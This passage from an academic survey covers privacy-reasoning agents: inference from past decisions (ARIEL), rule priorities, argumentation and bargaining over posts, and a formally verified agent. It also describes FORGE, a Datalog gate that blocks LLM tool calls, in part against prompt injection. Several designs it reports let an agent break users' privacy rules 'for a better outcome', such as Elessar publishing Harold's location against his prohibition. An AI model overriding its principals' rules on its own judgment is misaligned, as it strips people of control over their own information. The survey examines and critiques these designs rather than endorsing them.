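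The rules also apply when both levels are equal, so a coarse ranking is risky. If the model puts the full and partial numbers on the same level for official identifiers, Alice's approval of the partial number also counts as approval of the full one.

### When past decisions disagree

Past decisions can also count as votes in opposite directions. Suppose a dentist asks for Alice's home address for billing. She once gave a courier her address for billing, and she ranks the courier as less trusted than the dentist, so this counts as a vote to share. But she once refused to give the same dentist her phone number for billing, and a phone number is less sensitive than an address, so this counts as a vote to refuse. The votes are tied, so the agent asks Alice. If she had also given her address to a bookshop she trusts as little as the courier, the agent would share it by two votes to one.

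A split vote always means that the ranking and the past decisions contradict each other. According to Alice's ranking, giving the dentist her phone number is less serious than giving the courier her address, yet she refused the first request and approved the second. Either the model ranked or placed something wrongly, or her decisions do not follow a ranking of this kind, and counting votes cannot show which. Flemings and colleagues mention that ARIEL could ask the user whenever votes conflict, which seems the better design for sensitive information. Conflicts between different people's rules need other methods.

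### Tests on two surveys

To test ARIEL, Flemings and colleagues used people's answers to two existing surveys. From the university survey by Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, they took the 302 people with enough usable answers. The other survey is about voice assistants in the home, with questions such as whether the assistant's provider may share a user's emails with their partner. They sampled 500 of its 1,730 participants. They removed neutral answers and those that called a question senseless, and treated 60 of each person's answers as past decisions and 10 as new requests. This gave 5,000 new requests for the smart home and 3,020 for education.

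The experiments compared ARIEL with ordinary prompting, in which a language model judges the text of the request directly. The model received the request alone, the request with some general norms, or the request with the user's 60 past decisions. A fourth version included the past decisions and also let the model answer "undetermined".

The main measure is the F1 score for "appropriate", which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of the agent's approvals that the user agreed with, and recall is the share of the user's approvals that the agent found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Requests that a system leaves undetermined do not count towards its score. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 were:

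| Method | Smart home | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 27.1 | 62.9 |
| General norms | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Past decisions | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| Past decisions, may answer "undetermined" | 80.0 | 74.4 |
| ARIEL | 87.4 | 84.8 |

Past decisions helped much more than general norms. On the education data, the norms even made GPT-5 worse at predicting what individuals would approve. But the sample of norms was small, with six widely accepted flows and five widely rejected ones.

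Flemings and colleagues claim that ARIEL cuts the error by 40.6 per cent, a figure that comes from the last two education scores. If error means the distance from a perfect 100, it fell from 25.6 to 15.2, which is a 40.6 per cent reduction.

### Comparing the same requests

The two scores cover different requests. ARIEL answered only 1,603 of the 3,020 education requests and left the rest for the user, while GPT-5 with past decisions and the "undetermined" option answered 2,961. If ARIEL mostly skipped the harder requests, that would raise its score without making its judgments any better.

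Flemings and colleagues also report how ordinary prompting with past decisions did on the requests that ARIEL answered and on those it left open, which allows a fairer comparison. All scores are F1 for "appropriate":

| Data and model | Requests ARIEL answered | ARIEL | Prompting, same requests | Gain | Prompting, requests ARIEL left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education, GPT-5 | 1,603 of 3,020 | 84.8 | 82.0 | 2.8 | 65.3 |
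| Education, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,681 of 3,020 | 84.1 | 78.7 | 5.4 | 58.6 |
| Education, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,608 of 3,020 | 84.0 | 81.8 | 2.2 | 68.3 |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 3,810 of 5,000 | 87.4 | 85.7 | 1.7 | 60.4 |
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3,797 of 5,000 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 0.2 | 69.6 |
| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,824 of 5,000 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 0.1 | 68.1 |

On the same requests, ARIEL's gain with GPT-5 on the education data is 2.8 points instead of 10.4. The 2.8-point gain cuts the error by about 16 per cent. With Gemini and Claude on the smart-home data, ARIEL gains almost nothing. The scores for "inappropriate" differ by at most 2.1 points, and Claude's is slightly lower with ARIEL on the smart-home data.

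Most of ARIEL's advantage therefore comes from choosing which requests to answer. Flemings and colleagues also write that identifying the requests to escalate drives the gains in accuracy. The last column supports this, since ordinary prompting did far worse on the requests that ARIEL left open. The entailment rules predict Alice's decision only slightly better than a good language model does, but they are a useful test of whether her past decisions are enough to predict it.

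Language models are not good at recognising undetermined requests when they are just given the option to answer "undetermined". GPT-5 gave that answer for only 59 of the 3,020 education requests. Gemini gave it for 695, and its score rose from 69.9 to 75.5.

Escalating the requests with low-confidence predictions might be simpler than ARIEL and work just as well. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts whether a user will let an AI agent use an item of data. It learns from the decisions of the user and of similar users, and gives each prediction a confidence score. Its predictions were 85.1 per cent accurate across all requests, and 94.4 per cent accurate on the 25.9 per cent with the highest confidence scores. These figures do not show whether the system is better than ARIEL, because they come from different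 data and measure accuracy instead of F1. Flemings and colleagues did not compare ARIEL with a confidence threshold that escalates equally often.

ARIEL achieves its accuracy partly by asking the user to decide. It returned about a quarter of the smart-home requests and nearly half of the education requests, which is a lot for a system meant to reduce privacy fatigue. Alice's answers would add to her past decisions, so ARIEL should need to ask her less often. In a test with Gemini on the smart-home data, cutting the past decisions from 60 to 20 lowered ARIEL's score by 3.4 per cent and ordinary prompting's by 8.8 per cent. But ARIEL also answered substantially fewer requests, which probably kept its score from falling further.

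The case for ARIEL may be stronger with small models. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, the education score rose from 63.4 to 80.4. Part of that rise must come from selection, since there is no comparison on the same requests for this model, but a weak model also has more to gain from fixed rules. Small models can run on a user's own device, so Alice would not have to send her private decisions to a company to protect her privacy.

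### Wrong rankings and contradictory people

Flemings and colleagues examined 20 wrong judgments that ARIEL made on the smart-home data with Gemini. Ten came from a wrong ranking, typically because a recipient such as housemates appeared only once or twice in the past decisions. Five came from placing a value on the wrong level. Transmission principles in this survey combined a purpose with a condition, which made them hard to place. In the other five, the user's past decisions contradicted their judgment of the new request.

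One participant had refused to let the assistant share bank details with a finance add-on for making transactions. The new request was the same but had no stated purpose. ARIEL's ranking treats that as more serious, so ARIEL refused the request, but the participant had approved it. The approval may have been careless, since each person judged about 180 situations. But someone could also worry more about a program that makes transactions than about one with no stated purpose, in which case the ranking is at fault. Flemings and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell an error in ARIEL's reasoning from an inconsistency in the user's decisions.

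The researchers also examined 20 errors that Gemini made under ordinary prompting that required it to explain its reasoning before answering. In 14 of them, it wrongly treated different things as equivalent, for example by assuming that a user who had approved close friends and parents would also approve housemates. ARIEL relies on the same kind of guess about housemates, but puts it in a ranking that Alice could read and correct. She could also trace a judgment to particular past requests. The researchers propose an interface for this but leave it to future work.

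Newer models still have difficulty predicting individuals' decisions. Guo and colleagues tested whether 12 models could predict people's answers about disclosures, all from situations that violate common privacy norms. The best model, GPT-5.4, was right 61.9 per cent of the time without any past decisions and 72.5 per cent with a person's answers from six earlier situations. Some errors came from inferring rules that were too simple. One small model inferred that a user accepted anything from a trusted sender, so it wrongly predicted that the user would accept all nine versions of a friend's message about his investments.

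Rules are especially hard to infer for people whose decisions depend heavily on context. Wu and colleagues describe a participant who was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the smart home but not about finance, shopping or social life. Their system predicted this person's decisions with only 49 per cent accuracy. Such preferences are not contradictory, but patterns in one area of life do not predict decisions in another.

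ARIEL also applies each ranking of information types to every situation, so a single ranking cannot represent someone whose priorities change with the situation. Flemings and colleagues give the example of someone who considers their income more sensitive than their social security number when dealing with a parent, but less sensitive when dealing with a friend.

The tests also measure only whether ARIEL's decisions match the user's, so ARIEL is scored as correct even when it repeats a decision that exposes the user. Wu and colleagues found that people often grant agents too much or too little access. Each participant in the ARIEL data answered in one sitting, so the tests don't cover preferences that change over time. Neither survey asked about AI agents acting for the participants, and people may decide differently when an agent does the sharing. ARIEL also assumes that requests are genuine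 and relies on other parts of the system to detect impostors.

Flemings and colleagues did not test ARIEL on users with no past decisions. With no past requests to compare, it would hand every request back to the user. Starting with general norms would avoid this, but those norms predicted individual decisions poorly. The researchers suggest asking new users a few well-chosen questions, which would bring back some of the work of stating preferences in advance.

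## Exceptions and conflicts between rules

Whether Alice writes her rules herself or a program infers them from her past decisions, two of them can give opposite answers to the same request. Suppose she has told her agent never to share her diagnosis, and has also told it to give emergency doctors whatever they need to treat her. One evening she arrives at a hospital unconscious, and Dr Khan in the emergency department asks the agent for her diagnosis. As strict rules, which allow no exceptions, her two instructions are:

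```
Rule 3:  F send(agent, R, alice, diagnosis)  ←  recipient(R)
Rule 4:  O send(agent, R, alice, T)          ←  emergency_doctor(R), needs(R, T)
```

Let *a* stand for sending Dr Khan the diagnosis. The rules then give:

```
1.  F a        Rule 3, R = khan
2.  O a        Rule 4, R = khan, T = diagnosis
3.  P a        from 2, since whatever is obligatory is permitted
4.  not F a    from 3, since a permitted act is not forbidden
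```

Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other, so the policy would permit anything, as in Åqvist's paradox. A simpler program that applies only the first matching rule would avoid this, but its answer would depend on the order in which Alice entered her rules. She could also rewrite Rule 3 so that it does not cover emergency doctors, much as DeYoung and colleagues put HIPAA's exceptions inside the norms they belong to, but she would then have to edit Rule 3 for every new exception.

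### Defeasible rules and priorities

A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it. If a double arrow marks such rules, Alice's policy becomes:

```
Rule 3:    F send(agent, R, alice, diagnosis)  ⇐  recipient(R)
Rule 4:    O send(agent, R, alice, T)          ⇐  emergency_doctor(R), needs(R, T)
Priority:  Rule 4 > Rule 3
```

The conditions of both rules hold for Dr Khan, and their conclusions conflict. Rule 4 has priority, so the program drops the conclusion of Rule 3, and the agent sends the diagnosis. When Acme asks, only Rule 3 applies and the agent refuses. If Alice's former husband is also an emergency doctor and she doesn't want him to know, she can add a rule that forbids sending him anything and rank it above Rule 4, without changing the other two.

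In *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents*, Ganascia proposes that when rules conflict, the most specific one should apply. He starts from reports at a March 2006 symposium about software assistants that managed people's diaries, one of which had telephoned its owner at 3 a.m. to say that his 10 o'clock flight would be late. Ganascia wants such agents to be more discreet, but he notes that people also want them to be helpful and truthful, and that an assistant may sometimes have to lie to protect its owner's privacy. Under his proposal, someone hiding a friend in occupied France would generally tell the truth, but a more specific rule would let them lie to people who do not deserve it, such as the Gestapo.

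Alice could avoid ranking many pairs of rules by letting the more specific rule override the more general one, but someone would still have to choose the priority between Rules 3 and 4. Rule 3 covers one item and every recipient, while Rule 4 covers one kind of recipient and every item, so neither is a special case of the other.

To carry out this kind of reasoning, Ganascia recommends answer set programming, a rule language in which "not" means that the program cannot derive a statement. Alice's two rules and their priority would be:

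```
required(R)   ←  emergency_doctor(R), needs(R, diagnosis)
forbidden(R)  ←  recipient(R), not required(R)
```

The program looks for answer sets, which are consistent sets of conclusions that the rules fully support. Here it finds only one, in which sending the diagnosis is required for Dr Khan and forbidden for Acme. If Alice had set no priority, each rule would apply only if the other did not:

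```
required(R)   ←  emergency_doctor(R), needs(R, diagnosis), not forbidden(R)
forbidden(R)  ←  recipient(R), not required(R)
```

There are now two answer sets, one that requires the agent to send Dr Khan the diagnosis and one that forbids it. This is better than a contradiction, because each answer set is consistent and the agent releases nothing to Acme in either, but the rules still don't determine whether the agent should send the diagnosis.

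### Who sets the priorities

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) uses answer set programming to represent whole ethical theories. The program works out what an action would cause and rates the consequences as good or bad. To rate a consequence, it multiplies the number of people affected by a weight for their group and a weight for the value or right at stake. It then applies a theory of right action. An action is permissible by default, unless the theory shows that it is not.

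A test of the program has a doctor choose between three experimental treatments. Under the third treatment, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

| Treatment | Cured, of 100 | Die | Unchanged | Theory that permits only this treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | Choose the option whose worst consequence is least bad |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | Doctrine of double effect |
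| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | Act utilitarianism (choose the best overall consequences) |

The doctrine of double effect allows an action with a bad side effect only if, among other conditions, the bad effect is not the means to the good one. This condition rules out Gamma. A strict rule against causing death forbids all three treatments.

Even a single theory can give a different verdict when its inputs change. The results in the table are based on helpfulness as the only value. When Berreby and colleagues replaced it with a right to life, act utilitarianism permitted only Alpha, because the 65 patients whom Alpha leaves unchanged now count in its favour. Berreby and colleagues want to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program, but much of it remains with the person who chooses the program's weights and theories.

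Alice can rank her own preferences, but she cannot rank one above Rule 4 if that rule restates a law. The agent's record of who may change each rule must therefore also cover who may change priorities. Designers also set priorities when they choose defaults. In PriGuard, for example, excluding someone from a post takes priority over including them unless the user reverses this.

### Arguing over a photo

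Alice's priorities cannot settle a conflict with Bob, who has his own rules and may not accept her ranking. *An Argumentation Approach for Resolving Privacy Disputes in Online Social Networks* (Kökciyan, Yaglikci and Yolum, 2016) describes PriArg, a system in which users' agents discuss a post before it goes up. PriArg uses assumption-based argumentation, in which an argument derives a conclusion from rules, facts and assumptions. Each assumption has a contrary, which an agent must derive to attack the argument through that assumption.

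In their main example, Alice wants to post a picture of Bob wearing a wristband from Oktoberfest, the Munich beer festival. Bob's privacy rule rejects any post that places him at a festival. Each argument after the first attacks an assumption of the one before:

| Agent | Argument | Assumptions | Result if the exchange ended here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | Alice wants to post the picture | The post is acceptable | share |
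| Bob's | The wristband shows that Bob was at a festival, so he rejects the post | The wristband is not an ordinary object | do not share |
| Alice's | A shop called Gifty sells the wristband, and anything a shop sells is ordinary | Gifty sells it | share |
| Bob's | Gifty's website is down, and a shop whose only website is down has closed | The site is down; Gifty has no other site | do not share |
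| Alice's | Gifty has a second web address | none | share |

The agents can ask other agents for help. Alice's agent learned from another agent that Gifty sells the wristband, and Bob's agent got its argument about the website from a friend's agent. Alice's last argument contains only facts, so nothing can attack it. Bob's agent has no reply, and Alice posts the picture.

The program decides the result by looking for an admissible set of arguments, one whose arguments do not attack each other and together counter every attack from outside the set. Alice's three arguments form such a set. She disputes only whether this picture reveals a festival, not Bob's wish to keep festivals private.

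The program does not assess how convincing an argument is, so a weak argument wins if nobody answers it. For example, Alice's rule about web addresses checks only that Gifty has a second address, not that it works. And even if Gifty had closed, people who bought wristbands there earlier would still be wearing them.

Kökciyan and colleagues compared PriArg's decisions with people's judgments. They interviewed 36 people from a university computer engineering department and surveyed 68 others online, asking about the first four stages of the dispute but not the last:

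| What has happened so far | Interviewees who would share | Survey respondents who would share | PriArg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has not consulted Bob | 83% | 65% | share |
| Bob objects | 6% | 7% | do not share |
| Alice replies that a shop sells the wristband | 53% | 21% | share |
| Bob replies that the shop has closed | 3% | 7% | do not share |

PriArg's decision matched the majority's in every case except the survey's third, where 79 per cent would not have shared the picture. The interviewees were more willing to share it than the survey respondents, possibly because the interviewers had repeatedly told them to be objective and to ignore their own privacy preferences. Some of those who refused thought Bob's objection deserved respect unless Alice had a very strong argument, and others thought the shop was a weak argument.

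For the people who wanted to protect Bob, the researchers suggest a skeptical version of the decision method, which accepts fewer arguments when there are several admissible sets. A skeptical agent would still share the picture in the third case, because the attacks between arguments in that case don't form a circle, and without a circle the standard skeptical and credulous methods accept the same arguments. Their other suggestion, giving arguments different strengths, addresses the problem. If Bob's assumption about the wristband outranked Alice's about the shop, her attack would fail. Someone would have to set those strengths, just as someone has to set the priorities between Alice's own rules.

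Bob also loses some privacy by arguing, because his agent has to tell Alice that he avoids being seen at festivals. The agent could give a vaguer reason, such as that he rejects pictures of leisure activities, but the agents in the example did not do this. PriArg also bases its arguments only on what users want and know, not on any shared norm about such pictures. In *Contextual Integrity for Augmentation-based Privacy Reasoning*, Ogunniye and Kökciyan propose combining argumentation with an ontology of Nissenbaum's theory.

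### Bargaining over the audience

Argument works poorly when two people agree on the facts but want different things. PriNego instead lets agents bargain over who will see a post. In its first version, the person posting always gave in. *Preserving Privacy as Social Responsibility in Online Social Networks* (Kekulluoglu, Kokciyan and Yolum, 2018) extends it so that both sides can refuse an offer, and a side that concedes now can get something in return later.

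Suppose Bob wants to show ten people a picture of Alice in a restaurant. Alice does not want colleagues to see her leisure pictures, and gives this rule a weight of 6 out of 10. Two colleagues, David and Irene, are in the audience. She also doesn't want Errol to see any picture of her, with a weight of 3. Her agent calculates how acceptable the post is:

```
1 − (6 × 2 people + 3 × 1 person) / (10 × 3 people)  =  0.5
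```

The divisor is the highest possible weight times the number of unwanted viewers. Bob's score is the share of his original audience that remains, so it starts at 1. Alice accepts only scores of at least 0.8, and Bob accepts only scores of at least 0.7.

In the points version, each of them starts with five points for dealing with the other. Bob can pay Alice to accept a post, which raises her score by 0.1 for each point and lowers his by the same amount. The strategies give these results:

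| Strategy | People Bob removes | Points Bob pays | Alice's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice raises her most important objection first | David and Irene | none | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Alice raises all her objections at once | David, Irene and Errol | none | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Points, first picture | nobody | 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Points, second similar picture | David | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

After the second picture Bob has no points left, so to post a third he would have to remove people from its audience until Alice was satisfied. Alice has ten points, which she can use to post pictures of him. But all three people she wanted to exclude have already seen the first picture, and the points cannot undo that. If she rarely posts, the points are also worth much less to her than to someone who posts every day.

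To find realistic rules, Kekulluoglu and colleagues interviewed ten people they knew. One, a teacher, did not want students and their parents to see her beach pictures. The researchers then simulated 25 pairs of users on part of a real Facebook network, giving them rules like those from the interviews with random weights. In every post, the uploader's plan broke all the rules of the other person. They measured the results by multiplying the two scores and reducing the product when the scores were far apart:

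```
preserved privacy = u1 × u2 × (1 − |u1 − u2|)
```

Scores of 0.7 and 0.8 give 0.50, while scores of 1 and 0.56 have the same product but give only 0.31.

Bargaining without points scored better overall than letting the uploader decide, but only because it did much better when both people were flexible. When at least one person was strict, meaning they wanted most of the audience removed, letting the uploader decide scored better. The points version in which Alice's agent raises all its objections at once did significantly better overall than bargaining without points, and points also helped in strict pairs. Results improved further when the agents tried bargaining without points first and used points only where needed.

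The name "preserved privacy" is misleading, however, because it measures how evenly the two sides compromise. If they cannot agree and nobody posts the picture, the uploader's score is 0, so preserved privacy is also 0, even though the other person's privacy is intact. This is why letting the uploader decide could score better with strict people, even though they had the most to lose from it. The uploader may also ignore the result of a negotiation and post the picture anyway.

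### When one agent argues better

In the wristband dispute, Bob lost because his agent ran out of replies. An agent whose user has supplied more rules, or knows better-informed people, therefore has an advantage. Di Scala and Yolum (2023), in *PACCART*, worry that agents will serve some people worse than others, because people differ in how much they know about privacy and how hard they try to protect it. Their agent uses the same kind of dispute as PriArg but adapts to its user in three ways:

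- It reveals the shortest useful argument at each turn.
- It sorts its rules and facts into levels by how much the user wants to hide them. Users who know more about privacy get more levels.
- When it has used up one level, it either moves on to a more sensitive one or gives up. For a highly motivated user, it moves on only 25 per cent of the time.

In simulations with 200 generated disputes, an agent without these adaptations won 18.5 per cent of the time and kept 66 per cent of its information hidden. For all five types of user, the average of the adapted agent's win rate and concealment rate was between 60 and 70 per cent. Di Scala and Yolum conclude that no type of user is at a disadvantage.

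That conclusion depends on counting a hidden fact as equal to a win. Agents for the users most committed to privacy hid the most but won least often, while agents for the least concerned users won most often. So the person who cares most about keeping a photo private is the most likely to lose the dispute over it. The agents also took both sides of the same generated disputes, so the test doesn't cover a user like Bob who has less to argue with.

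The researchers also asked 105 people how much they would trust such an agent, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.9 for the basic agent and 3.5 for one with all the improvements, which also included teamwork and explanations. Trust increased significantly in every group except the most privacy-minded. Participants rated the agents from descriptions and did not use the agents themselves.

### Overriding a rule for a better outcome

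The agents described so far follow their users' rules or bargain over them, but some designs let an agent break a rule on its own judgment. *Context-Based Reasoning on Privacy in Internet of Things* (Kökciyan and Yolum, 2017) considers household devices and other connected objects that exchange information. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, these agents use the norms of a context to calculate whether sharing is appropriate, and they "can choose to violate privacy for a better outcome". For example, a sensor in Alice's home might tell a neighbour that she has fallen, although she has asked it to keep her health private.

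One reason for such freedom is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. *TURP* (2020), a later paper, argues that connected devices are too numerous and varied for that, and that they should instead reason from norms, context and trust. Before a device relies on information from others, it assesses how trustworthy they are. Bob's agent had no comparable check when it accepted a friend's claim that a website was down.

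Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Elessar*, give a full procedure for deciding when rules and people's values conflict. Their agents know about commitments and prohibitions, but nothing forces them to comply. In one example, Frank meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Frank has promised to keep his mother Grace informed of where he is, and he enjoys telling everyone. Harold has forbidden him to share Harold's location publicly. Frank's agent chooses in seven steps:

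1. It rates how well each option serves each value of each person, taking the norms into account. The values are pleasure, privacy, recognition and security.
2. For each value, it finds the best and worst rating among the options.
3. It calculates how far each option falls short of the best rating, as a fraction of the distance between best and worst, and multiplies this by the weight the person gives the value. The sum of these losses is S.
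4. It records the largest single loss as R.
5. It rescales S and R so that the best option gets 0 and the worst gets 1, and combines them into a score Q. In the example, each counts for half.
6. It ranks the options by S, R and Q.
7. It chooses the option with the lowest Q if that option is clearly ahead or also has the lowest S and R. Otherwise, it may choose any option whose Q is close to the lowest.

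Harold gives his privacy a weight of 4 and his other values a weight of 1. Frank gives pleasure and recognition a weight of 2 each, and privacy and security a weight of 1. Grouping the losses by person gives:

| Who learns the location | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Grace | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

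The agent tells only Grace, which keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's prohibition. But this result depends on the weights. If Harold had given his privacy a weight of 1, like his other values, Q would be 0 for telling everyone and 1 for telling only Grace. The agent would then publish Harold's location despite his prohibition. It would do the same if Harold's weights stayed as they were and Frank raised the weight of his own pleasure from 2 to 5.

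Ajmeri and colleagues include R for fairness, following the philosopher John Rawls's idea of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. However, R is the largest loss on a single value, not the largest loss to a person. The largest loss to any one person is 5 if only Grace knows and 4 if everyone does, so an agent that minimised that loss would not choose to tell only Grace.

To test Elessar, the researchers asked 58 students whom they would tell about their location in eight situations, such as visiting a drug rehabilitation centre or being stuck in a hurricane. They then simulated 580 agents with these preferences and compared four ways of choosing:

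| Method | Average experience | Worst individual experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Follow only the agent's own user | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Choose the most restrictive option | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Choose the most common preference | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness here is higher when the gap between the best-off and worst-off users is smaller. Elessar also had the highest fairness and the best experience for the worst-off user in three further simulations, one with mostly cautious users, one with mostly moderate users and one with mostly relaxed users. In the simulation with mostly relaxed users, following the most common preference gave a very slightly better average experience than Elessar did.

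The most restrictive option did worst on all three measures, even in the society of mostly cautious users. People in the simulation lose out when an agent shares too little as well as when it shares too much. One student, for example, wanted to share their location with everyone during a hurricane. The simulation's result is evidence against resolving every conflict by withholding information. But the simulation calculates experience with weighted sums much like those Elessar uses to choose, so it is better evidence that the procedure works as designed than that real users would be happier. None of the measures counts how often an agent broke a prohibition.

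### Weights or guarantees

Weighing has the advantage of accounting for how much is at stake. Under Alice's priority, her agent would send her diagnosis to any emergency doctor who needs it, whether to save her life or to choose a painkiller for a sprained ankle. An agent that weighs reasons could treat these cases differently. It could also let several minor reasons together outweigh one major reason, which a simple ranking of rules cannot express.

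But if other interests can outweigh a preference, it no longer guarantees anything. If Alice's agent weighs her wish to keep her diagnosis from Acme against her colleagues' interest in knowing it, the agent will release the diagnosis when there are enough colleagues or their interest has a large enough weight. People also have a reason to exaggerate their weights, as the example of Frank's pleasure shows. Ajmeri and colleagues accept that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and suggest that sanctions may be necessary.

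The two approaches can be combined. In Berreby and colleagues' version of double effect, the program rejects any action that is bad in itself, however large its benefits, and any other action must still do more good than harm. Alice could similarly mark a few rules as absolute, and her agent would discard every option that breaks one of them before weighing the rest. This seems the best design for information as sensitive as a diagnosis, because Alice would know which of her rules the agent can never override.

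She would have to choose those rules carefully, because making both Rule 3 and Rule 4 absolute would leave the agent with no acceptable response to Dr Khan's request. The agent could then refer the decision to her. *Taking Situation-Based Privacy Decisions* (Kökciyan and Yolum, 2022) describes an assistant that does this when it recognises that a situation is inherently ambiguous. But Alice is unconscious, so she would need to have ranked the two rules in advance.

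## Making rules bind an agent's actions

An absolute rule protects Alice only if her agent cannot act against it. The rule can be built into the agent's deliberation, so that the agent consults it whenever it chooses an action. Alternatively, an enforcement gate, a program outside the agent's reasoning, can check each action the agent proposes and allow or block it. Which method works better depends largely on how the agent was built. If a programmer has written every step of the agent's deliberation, another program can check those steps in advance, but an agent built on a large language model has no such steps to check and may fail to follow a rule in its instructions.

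### A privacy agent with a proof

*Safeguard Privacy for Minimal Data Collection with Trustworthy Autonomous Agents* (Xu, Dennis and Mustafa, 2024) describes an agent that responds to an app's requests for personal data on the user's behalf. Like the Delft agents, it has beliefs, goals and plans, a design known as belief-desire-intention (BDI). Its programming language, Gwendolen, has an exact mathematical definition, so a program can verify the agent's behaviour.

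A plan has a trigger that starts it, a guard that lists what the agent must believe, and a body that lists the steps to take. With the notation slightly tidied, one plan is:

```
+!pr(gps, vibe) : { B request(home_address, vibe) }
       ←  +decline(gps), send(user, decline(gps))
```

The trigger is the goal of checking a request by a health app called Vibe for the user's GPS data. The guard requires the agent to believe (B) that Vibe has also requested the user's home address. If the agent believes this, it records that it declines the GPS data and sends this recommendation to the user. The address reveals where someone lives and GPS data reveal when they are out, so the two together would help a burglar.

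Vibe can request ten items. The agent tries its plans in order and uses the first whose guard is true:

| Vibe requests | Guard | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status, occupation or education | none | decline |
| Date of birth | none | offer an age range instead |
| GPS data | Vibe has also requested the home address | decline |
| Body mass index | Vibe has also requested date of birth and gender, and already provides workout and diet plans and monitors activity | decline |
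| Anything else | none | approve |

The last plan makes the agent allow actions by default. This is an odd choice for a design based on data minimisation, the principle in European data protection law that a service should collect only what it needs.

### What the proof shows

To verify the agent, Xu and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system. They let any combination of requests and user knowledge reach the agent in any order. They proved several properties, including these three:

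- The agent never approves, declines and substitutes the GPS data all at once.
- If Vibe requests the GPS data, the agent eventually gives one of these responses.
- If Vibe has requested both the home address and the GPS data, and the agent has neither approved nor substituted the GPS data, the agent eventually declines the GPS data.

Two of these properties are weaker than they look. As printed, the first only prevents the agent from giving all three responses to the same request, so an agent that both approved and declined a request would still satisfy it. The third fails to protect the user if Vibe requests the GPS data before the home address. The guard of the GPS plan is false when the GPS request arrives, so the last plan approves it. No plan restricts the address, so the agent approves that request too. Vibe then has both items, but the property still holds because it applies only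 when the agent has not approved the GPS data.

Alice's appointment and the clinic's timetable raised the same problem, which the logic of Aucher and colleagues solved by forbidding whichever message came second. Here, an additional plan could make the agent decline the address once it has approved the GPS data. Checking the stronger property that the agent never approves both would have exposed the gap.

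The properties also concern only what the agent believes. The formula for "the agent declines the GPS data" means that the agent's records contain a refusal. Xu and colleagues aim to prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option that it believes it should not choose. This allows for mistakes caused by false beliefs. Their model also leaves out what the user does with the recommendation, so the proof remains valid even if she taps "accept all" anyway and Vibe gets the data.

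The agent is fairly fast, taking 3 seconds to respond to 100 simultaneous requests and about 4 minutes for 5,000. Verification takes much longer because the number of situations to explore grows exponentially with the number of items. It is slowest when requests can arrive one after another, for which the reported timings cover at most seven items. Developers verify the agent before anyone uses it, and Xu and colleagues suggest limiting verification to small groups of items that affect one another. They leave conflicts between privacy requirements to future work.

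### A tool call at the gate

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe FORGE, a gate that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy written in Datalog. FORGE is for agents built on language models, which act through tool calls such as requests to read a file or send an email. Because a document may contain hidden instructions that mislead the model, an attack known as prompt injection, the researchers make no assumptions about how the agent reasons and treat it as a component that might attempt anything.

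FORGE records messages, tool calls and their results as events, along with the earlier events each one may depend on. It treats a language model's message as depending on every message the model was given, which is cautious because the model may have used only some of them.

Suppose Acme's personnel office asks why Alice will be away on Tuesday, and Alice tells her agent to reply. The agent finds a letter from Northside among her files and drafts an email that mentions her diabetes session. FORGE records four events:

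```
e1   Alice asks the agent to answer Acme's question
e2   the agent calls read_file on northside_letter
e3   the file system returns the letter
e4   the agent calls send_email, addressed to Acme's personnel office
```

A policy for Alice in this style could be:

```
Health(E)  ←  ToolResult(E, read_file, F), MedicalFile(F)
Health(E)  ←  DependsOn(E, D), Health(D)
Deny(A)    ←  SendEmail(A, R), worksFor(R, C), employer(C, alice), Health(A)
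```

Under the first two rules, an event carries health information if it returns the contents of a medical file, or if it depends on another event that carries health information. The second rule can apply repeatedly, so it covers dependency chains of any length. The third rule blocks any email to someone who works for Alice's employer if the email carries health information.

The email has not gone out yet. FORGE now takes these steps:

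1. It pauses the call and finds the message that led to it.
2. It waits until its record of the earlier events is complete.
3. It collects facts about the action, about the events it depends on, and about the verified identity of whoever the agent is acting for.
4. A Datalog program called Soufflé derives everything that follows from these facts and the policy.
5. If the result includes `Deny`, FORGE blocks the call, even if the result also includes `Allow`. If it includes only `Allow`, the call goes ahead. If it includes neither, FORGE applies a default.

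For Alice's policy, Soufflé derives:

```
1.  ToolResult(e3, read_file, northside_letter)   recorded event
2.  MedicalFile(northside_letter)                 stored fact
3.  Health(e3)                                    from 1 and 2
4.  DependsOn(e4, e3)                             recorded dependency
5.  Health(e4)                                    from 3 and 4
6.  SendEmail(e4, hr_office)                      recorded action
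7.  worksFor(hr_office, acme)                     stored fact
8.  employer(acme, alice)                         stored fact
9.  Deny(e4)                                      from 5, 6, 7 and 8
```

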